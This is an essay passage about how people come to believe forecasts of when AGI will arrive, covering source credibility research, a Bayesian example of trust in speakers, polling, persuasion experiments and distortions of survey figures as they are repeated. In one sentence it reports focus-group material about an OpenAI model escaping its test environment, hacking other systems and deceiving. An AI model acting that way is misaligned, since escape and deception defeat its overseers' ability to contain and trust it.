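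When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, improving it can make the group less accurate. When a tenth of the people use the AI, Wang finds two points at which a small improvement in its accuracy raises the chance of a wrong cascade, by about three and four percentage points. At these points, the AI becomes just reliable enough that people stop using their own evidence after hearing fewer other answers. Its accuracy then has to rise by roughly another four or five points before the chance of a wrong cascade returns to its earlier level.

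Wang's results are theoretical and assume that onlookers discount agreement that may come from a shared AI. If the bookkeeper's colleagues are no better at this than Enke and Zimmermann's participants were, they will see the longer runs of agreement without being as cautious about them as they should be.

Real chatbots also don't give every user the same answer, because people word their questions differently and use competing systems. Wang leaves both complications for later work. Applying the model to AI timelines would require knowing how many people get their dates from chatbots, how closely the chatbots' dates agree and how accurate they are. Nobody has measured the first two, and the third can't be measured until the dates arrive.

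## Why some communicators are believed and how far they change minds

People adopt someone else's date for AGI only if they believe that person, and they believe some speakers much more readily than others. Psychologists explain this by source credibility, which is how expert and how honest an audience thinks a speaker is. A speaker needs both. The bookkeeper would learn little from a company head who knew exactly how fast his AI was improving but lied about it, or from a sincere friend who had no idea. Because credibility depends on what the audience thinks, a highly credible speaker can still be wrong.

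### Expertise and honesty

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, the psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. Two of the four topics concerned the pace of technology. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear-powered submarine, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Another, on whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955, was credited to either Fortune magazine or a film gossip columnist.

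Right after reading, a net 23% of students who trusted the source had moved towards the article's view, compared with about 7% of those who didn't. Both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the figures were about 12% and 14%, so the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the claims but no longer connected them with the source. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this by reminding some participants, weeks later, who the speaker had been, and the difference came back. The bookkeeper may likewise remember "AGI by 2030" long after forgetting that she heard it from someone selling AI software.

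Later reviews found smaller and more conditional effects. A meta-analysis by Wilson and Sherrell (1993) found that, among experiments with a significant result, the source accounted for about 9% of the variation in persuasion, and 16% when an expert was compared with a non-expert. Including the experiments without significant results would lower both figures. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that distrusted messages become more persuasive over time only under certain conditions, most clearly when people learn the reason for distrust after taking in the message. A meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) found that credibility matters more to people who don't yet have an opinion on the subject. Many people have never thought about when AGI will arrive, so the first credible source they hear may have an unusually large effect.

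An audience has to guess whether a speaker is honest, and one clue is whether he gains from what he says. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had participants read an argument by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal was not very persuasive when he argued for weaker courts. When he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

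Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two biases an audience may suspect in a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given him a distorted picture, and reporting bias means that he knows the truth but won't tell it. Speaking against one's interest mainly removes the suspicion of reporting bias. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about its products is probably sincere, but his view may still be skewed by years spent among people who share his worry.

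### What a prediction does to trust in the speaker

Listeners also judge speakers by what they say. Bayesian models of testimony, such as those in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), treat the truth of a claim and the reliability of the speaker as two unknowns, and a single statement can change a listener's estimates of both.

Suppose the bookkeeper gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and then hears a speaker predict it. Before he spoke, she thought it 50% likely that he was reliable. A reliable speaker would make this prediction 90% of the time if AGI were coming by 2030 and 10% of the time if it weren't. An unreliable speaker, perhaps one who wants attention or investment, would make it 80% of the time either way. There are four possibilities:

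| Speaker | AGI by 2030? | Chance beforehand | Chance that he then predicts it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Reliable | No | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Unreliable | Yes | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Unreliable | No | 35% | 80% | 28% |

The last column adds up to 57%, the overall chance that she would hear this prediction. The cases where AGI is coming make up 13.5 + 12 = 25.5 of those 57 points, so her belief that it is coming rises from 30% to about 45%. The cases where the speaker is reliable make up 13.5 + 3.5 = 17 points, so her trust in him falls from 50% to about 30%.

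She now believes the prediction more and the speaker less. Given her starting view, a reliable speaker had only a 34% chance of predicting AGI by 2030, and an unreliable one had an 80% chance, so the prediction itself is evidence that he is unreliable. How strong that evidence is depends on what the listener already believed:

| Belief in AGI by 2030 beforehand | Belief afterwards | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
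|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 30% | 45% | 30% |
| 60% | 74% | 42% |
| 90% | 94% | 51% |

All four listeners began with 50% trust in him, but their trust now differs widely, which affects how far his next claim will move them. If he makes a similar claim about an unrelated question, the listener who began 90% confident in his first claim will multiply her odds by about 1.9, but the listener who began at 5% will multiply hers by only about 1.2. A speaker can therefore lose the trust of the people who most disagree with him by telling them what he thinks, even if he is right.

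The same numbers show why statements against interest carry weight. If this speaker had said AGI would not come by 2030, the bookkeeper's belief that it would come by then would have dropped from 30% to about 10%, and her trust in him would have risen to about 77%, because an unreliable speaker would rarely have said that.

He persuades her less if she suspects he is selling something than if she suspects he is guessing. If she feared only that he was guessing, and so would predict AGI by 2030 half the time whatever the truth, her belief would rise to 50% and her trust would fall only to about 40%.

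If AGI hasn't come by 2030, her trust in him should fall to 11%. If it has, her trust should rise only to 53%, because an unreliable speaker would probably have made the same prediction.

The method is sound, but any mistake in the starting belief carries through to the result. Most AI researchers expected a Millennium Prize problem to remain unsolved for decades, and anyone who shared that view had reason to put less trust in the forecasters who turned out to be right. The method also needs numbers that few listeners could supply, such as how often an unreliable speaker would predict early AGI. People probably make a rougher judgment, such as deciding that a speaker is strange because their claims sound strange.

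### Whom people say they trust about AI

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, compared with 35% of people who had never used AI and 30% of those very concerned about its long-term effects.

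Trust also varied with respondents' scores on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do. The lowest scorers trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. Higher scorers trusted university researchers most, but 26% of the top group trusted no one. Respondents mainly got information on AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so a university researcher's view probably reaches many of them through someone else.

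Few Americans say they trust the leaders of AI companies when pollsters ask about them directly. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in late September 2026 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot. In May, Morning Consult had shown 1,048 US adults a list of statements about AI companies and asked which they agreed with. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. Many respondents seem to have had no strong view of these leaders until a pollster asked them to choose between trust and distrust.

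Laughlin also reports net trust scores of −14 for AI companies and −22 for news organisations. The question was whether each could be trusted to use AI responsibly, so the scores don't show that Americans believe AI companies over journalists, since an employer, for example, can use AI responsibly without knowing anything about when AGI will arrive.

General trust in science is a weak guide to who will believe a warning. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison and grouped them by how far they accept science as a source of knowledge and guidance. In the group that accepts science most, 74.9% supported AI research, compared with 50.2% in the group that accepts it least. The groups differed little on risk, with 48.4% and 52.9% calling AI very or extremely risky for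 society. They differed more on benefits, which 36.6% of the first group and 18% of the second rated highly. People who look up to scientists may think of AI as one of science's achievements rather than something scientists are warning them about.

### An insider's warning

In September 2026 the public heard a warning about AI from people who seemed to have both expertise and something to lose. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage in building a large AI model, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views on X within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%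 and adding that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Many people refused to take Hubinger at his word. Axios describes two common readings of his post, one as a public relations nightmare and the other as deliberate "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. If the post was marketing, he would have said the same thing whether or not the risk was real, like the unreliable speaker in the example above. But what he said is hard to explain as marketing, because a claim that a product is powerful might attract investors, while an admission that nobody at the company knows how to control it is a poor advertisement. Coxon's resignation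 is even harder to explain that way.

The warning was also less new than it looked. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% to 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Someone who knew these figures, and knew that Hubinger's job is to study the danger, could have predicted roughly what he would say. His post should have shifted that person's beliefs much less than those of people who had never heard such a figure from inside an AI company.

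Polls later that month found widespread worry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most respondents to its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

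Comparing the September polls with Morning Consult's May poll doesn't reliably show that Coxon and Hubinger changed minds. In May, only 20% of respondents agreed that AI companies' products posed a real risk of ending civilisation, but they were picking from a long list of complaints about companies, whereas the September pollsters asked about the danger directly. Quinnipiac did compare its results with a March poll on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answer had hardly changed.

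Any effect probably differed by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress and could have heard the same warnings.

### Whether the messenger matters

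To find out what a messenger adds, researchers have to give different people the same message from different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics. They randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to five groups. Four groups read a short text, either on how AI could cut energy use in buildings or on how much electricity AI consumes, and the text cited either a scientific study or a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

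The content of the text had a large effect and the messenger almost none. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and those who read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited a scientist and 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Of the many outcomes tested, the messenger made a significant difference only to how much people preferred a refrigerator with AI, and chance alone would produce about one such result across so many tests.

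This is a weak test of credibility, however, because the news articles reported on scientists' work. Both versions therefore rested on the same expertise, and neither messenger had an obvious interest in deceiving anyone. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared Oppenheimer with Pravda. The experiment with news articles is more useful as evidence about intermediaries. Readers who got the findings from a journalist changed their minds as much as readers who got them from the scientist, at least when the wording was the same, which it rarely is in real life.

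The negative text discussed only electricity, but it also lowered people's ratings of AI's expected effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Readers of each of the four texts felt less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, by 3.7 to 5.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

Focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 hint at a larger messenger effect. The firm was looking for effective arguments for AI safety rules, and participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the three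 men with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

People can believe an incident happened without trusting a company head, which may be why it worked on participants who had no such trust. But Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For instance, it told the August groups openly that the danger sounded like science fiction, which could explain some of the improvement. Participants also had to trust Engagious's account of the incident, so the firm had replaced one kind of testimony with another.

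How a text reads can also affect its credibility, whoever wrote it. In *Lost Before Translation*, a 2026 study of messages passed between AI systems, readers rated texts about artificial sweeteners as more credible after a long chain of AI retellings than in the original, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Their intentions changed less than their credibility ratings.

### Telling people a date

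The experiment most relevant to AI timelines tested whether people worry more about their jobs when they hear that AI will arrive sooner. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060) and to be capable of replacing workers from software engineers to nurses. The control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

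UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, even though the dates in its three forecasts spanned 34 years. Reading any of the forecasts did make people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology.

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a forecast of imminent upheaval. The Bayesian example shows how that could happen. If a reader thinks the chance of transformative AI by 2026 is 5% and hears an expert predict it, her estimate rises to only 9% and her trust in the expert falls sharply. The same reader might find a forecast for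 2060 quite likely, so she keeps trusting the expert and takes the rest of the text, about nurses and software engineers, more seriously.

Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation remains a guess. Chance is another possible explanation. With three dates and several questions about jobs and policies, one significant result among the null ones is not surprising. Finding a significant effect for 2060 but not for 2026 or 2030 also doesn't show that the effects differ from one another.

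Bryson Gillette's survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents were told that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. If they answered after reading this description, the researchers' opinion had little effect on them, even though they named university AI researchers as the people they trusted most.

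Dates might still persuade people in other circumstances. The survey's readers saw one paragraph about an unnamed group of experts, whereas the bookkeeper heard a podcaster she had followed for years give a date and spend an hour explaining it. The experts' forecasts in 2024 also conflicted with most readers' experience of AI at the time. A forecast of 2030 would probably be easier to believe today.

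### Arguments about extinction

Warnings about extinction seem to have a clearer effect than dates. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias and disinformation, or as a benefit. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. Even after reading about extinction, people remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

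Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, and found no sign that it does. Campaigners draw different lessons, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages to mobilise the public should lead with concrete harms such as lost jobs. This fits the finding that people care more about such harms, but leading with jobs may not make anyone think extinction is more likely.

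A longer and more personal argument can move people further. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

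Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Left it unchanged | Lowered it | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
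| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if the talk was informative, since people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn. We would also expect it if Soares is simply a persuasive speaker whose listeners hadn't yet heard the other side. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. That may be the most worrying result of the evening, because they had known little about the subject an hour earlier.

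The figures are weak evidence about the general public. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Without a control group, there is no way to tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the sceptics among them may have left early. Respondents also picked from wide ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so someone whose estimate moved slightly across a boundary counts as having moved 20 points. Soares also co-wrote the study.

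AI specialists' views were harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Three warned of dangerous technology and were written by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts rapid AI progress. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, served as a comparison.

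Before reading, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and Russell's and Aschenbrenner's texts had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, which is enough to detect a large difference between texts but not a modest one.

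The written comments suggest why some experts resisted. One complained that the author extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another compared the reasoning to older predictions that computers would match the brain once they had as many components. These readers were judging the argument, and who wrote it would have made little difference to them. Field also found that the people least worried about catastrophe were the least familiar with safety research, and suggests that this unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. The scepticism could as easily explain the unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks AGI is far away has little reason to read about controlling it.

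### From worry to policy

Someone can become more worried about AI without wanting the government to do anything different, and the reverse also happens. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, people supported six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Menon and Zhang found that people became slightly more worried but did not change their policy views. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the text about AI's electricity use lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points.

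The largest test of political effects covered three countries. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Participants read an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or they read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions. The statements changed those shares as follows:

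| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign anything. It had no clear effect on which policies they preferred, since all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The statements mostly influenced people who had previously leaned the other way. Pessimists became less keen on intervention after reading the optimistic statement, and optimists became more concerned about jobs after reading the pessimistic one. None of the statements changed people's estimates of the risk to their own jobs.

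People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% signed one when they reached the link at the end of the survey.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they supported. With around 750 people in each group, they would probably have noticed if the full 6.7-point effect had survived, but they could easily have missed half of it. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have pushed the statement out of people's minds.

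Another trial may add evidence on behaviour. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people a short video on how technology replaces workers, how it makes them more productive, or, for comparison, an unrelated topic in economics. They planned to measure expectations about jobs, support for various policies, and whether people opt in to training in new skills. They scheduled the trial for June 2026, and its registry entry lists no results. The trial will not test the effect of credibility, because everyone sees the same kind of educational video and the speaker's identity doesn't vary.

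### What one message cannot show

In almost all of these experiments, people saw a single message and answered questions a few minutes later. An effect that vanishes in two months may not matter much for a person's timeline, but small effects can build up if someone hears a similar message every week. A person who listens to Patel for three years may hear hundreds of hours of argument about AI. Nobody can estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one message, because later messages might add less as the arguments become familiar, or more as trust grows.

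The participants also didn't choose their messengers, because researchers assigned the texts at random to tell whether a text caused a change. Outside a survey, people choose whom to listen to, partly based on whom they already agree with, and they can stop listening when they hear something they dislike. The sceptic whose trust falls to 15% in the Bayesian example would probably have turned off the podcast before the second prediction. An experiment that keeps her reading will therefore overstate the speaker's effect on people like her and may understate his effect on his regular audience.

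Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. At Harvard, the audience had just spent an hour with one of the researchers, who argued for one side.

None of the experiments measured people's probability of AGI by a given year before and after they heard a forecaster they already followed. The closest substitutes are Menon and Zhang's question about when jobs would disappear and Kestin and Soares's question about extinction. A better study would recruit a podcast's regular listeners in advance and ask them every few months for their timelines, whom they trust and what they have been reading. If someone had started this with Patel's audience before 13 November 2026, we could now see how many listeners changed their timelines when he did, how many trusted him less for changing his mind, and whether either effect lasted until Christmas.

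## How forecasts change as they are passed on

In most experiments on credibility, researchers wrote the message and everyone in a group read the same words. The bookkeeper, however, usually gets a forecast after a journalist, podcaster or colleague has shortened it, which can change what it claims.

When people pass on a forecast, they often replace a spread of probabilities with a single year. They also leave out a condition or a definition, present the views of a small group of respondents as those of "experts", or report an answer about other people's opinions as the probability of an event. Careful organisations do this too. The Forecasting Research Institute put its panel's 2050 date for AGI in a heading and explained only in the text below that the date assumed AGI would arrive before 2100.

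### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

In the summer of 2025 the institute gave LEAP, its expert panel, three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and does better work than any freelance software engineer or bookkeeper. The institute asked the experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. Their answers for the rapid scenario averaged 23%.

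The experts had forecast a vote. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published the results on 10 November and described the figure as a probability. The press took it from there. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The meaning of the number shifted a little at each step:

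| Where it appeared | What the 23% referred to |
|---|---|
| Survey question | The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" in 2030 |
| Footnote in the report | The probability that panelists will choose "rapid" |
| Main text of the report | The chance that the world will be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two |
| The institute's forum post | The chance of a rapid scenario |
| Gizmodo | The chance that the technology leaders are right |

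Gizmodo's version also dropped some definitions. Murphy and colleagues had written only that the rapid scenario came closest to some of the leaders' claims, and a single percentage can't be the chance of all of them because they differed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, while Elon Musk was sure that by 2030 it would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. Gizmodo also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same, and counted superforecasters as experts although the institute had surveyed them as a separate group.

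Four days after the report came out, Yarrow Bouchard posted *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* on the EA Forum, initially objecting that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, agreed to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three, but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. On 20 November Bouchard also objected that a share of a vote isn't a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

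The forum writer titotal then took up the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had reworded both the report and its forum post, which now said that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal published *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which explains why the difference matters.

### What an answer of 23% could mean

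Suppose a panelist thinks there is a probability p of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to recognise it as rapid. If it doesn't, she expects a share b to choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average she expects:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Panelists with very different views of AI could therefore all answer 23%:

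| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Her own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 60% | 3% | 35% |

The answer is sure to match her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. That is reasonable for some questions, such as Bouchard's example of whether the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull will have erupted again by 2050. Practically all volcanologists will agree on that by then, so the share a forecaster expects to say yes is also her probability of an eruption. That expectation is much less reasonable for "rapid progress", since panelists already disagree about what AI can do today. Murphy noted that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

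Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Some of the 23% may therefore come from people who gave their own probability of rapid progress, as the first version of the report implied. The institute could correct the wording but could not find out afterwards which question each person had answered.

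The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it can score a forecast of the panel's verdict. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the other panelists will say. He also objected that this error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that but pointed out that people often pick single findings out of a report, and thought this one was an obvious candidate. titotal thought a better survey would ask for each person's own probability and then, separately, for a prediction about the panel.

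The correction reached some later readers. In December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised the survey on his blog with the new wording. But a copy of the uncorrected report is still online, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives "23% odds" on rapid progress. The old version is also easier to repeat. A colleague can tell the bookkeeper in one clear, alarming sentence that experts see a 23% chance of AI outdoing every bookkeeper by 2030, but would need several sentences to explain "23% of the panel will say so".

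### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people repeated that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) traces two versions. The one on technology critic Tristan Harris's website specified that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction.

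The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) presented the first results as preliminary. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered the question behind the claim, which asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, so about half of those 162 gave a probability of 10% or more.

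Harris kept the part about control but left out disempowerment, which could mean a future in which people survive without any say in it. Tegmark left out both. Dropping control matters because AI Impacts had also asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in general, and the median answer to that was 5%. (Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The researchers' answers were inconsistent in the same way as their dates for tasks and occupations.)

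The 4% response rate that critics often cite is also misleading. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* gets it by dividing the 162 answers to this question by the 4,271 invitations to the survey. But AI Impacts explains that it assigned different versions of the question to different respondents, so most of the other people invited never saw this one. The survey's response rate was 17%. With 162 answers, the share who gave at least 10% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is modest compared with the effect of choosing the wording with the highest median.

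DailyAI reports that in the larger 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, depending on the wording. "Between a third and a half" would have been a fair summary, and "half" was the top of the range. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* instead reported, accurately, that half of the researchers put it at 5% or more.

The median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading it as 5% of researchers expecting such an outcome. This mistake turns a probability into a share of people, the reverse of what happened with the 23%.

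### A title that people read as a forecast

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The year in the title was closer to the forecasters' mode, the year they thought most likely, than to their median, but many readers took it for the median.

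The most likely year in a forecast and its median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year. The total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. A forecaster who wants to write a detailed story has to choose one year, and the most likely one is a sensible choice. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

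Their full distributions were far wider than either date suggests. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Both thought superintelligence might be a year or two away but also saw a 10% chance that it would take more than another century.

That month the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The expert, Kokotajlo, had moved his dates later, but they were for AI reaching certain abilities, not for the destruction of humanity. Readers who thought he had predicted catastrophe in 2027 could easily conclude that his prediction had failed, though 2027 was still a year away. By April he had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier again, and in November the forecasters all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027.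 By then, people who had misread the title AI 2027 were closer to the forecasters' current view than people who had followed the news about the delay.

### Were the superforecasters bullish?

In some disputes, every number in the summary is correct and the disagreement is about emphasis. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published another wave of its panel, with questions about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its blog post the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this kind of progress.

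Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post left out why the superforecasters chose early dates. The full report says many respondents thought the test favours AI. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and testers try several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Respondents who gave early dates were therefore not necessarily optimistic about AI's judgment.

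Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading. The blog post did mention that people dispute the significance of the milestone, and one superforecaster whom Good Judgment quotes thought that beating the human score would be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment also chose a favourable way to compare scores. It describes superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on one group of questions, where they scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). By the same scores, the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller.

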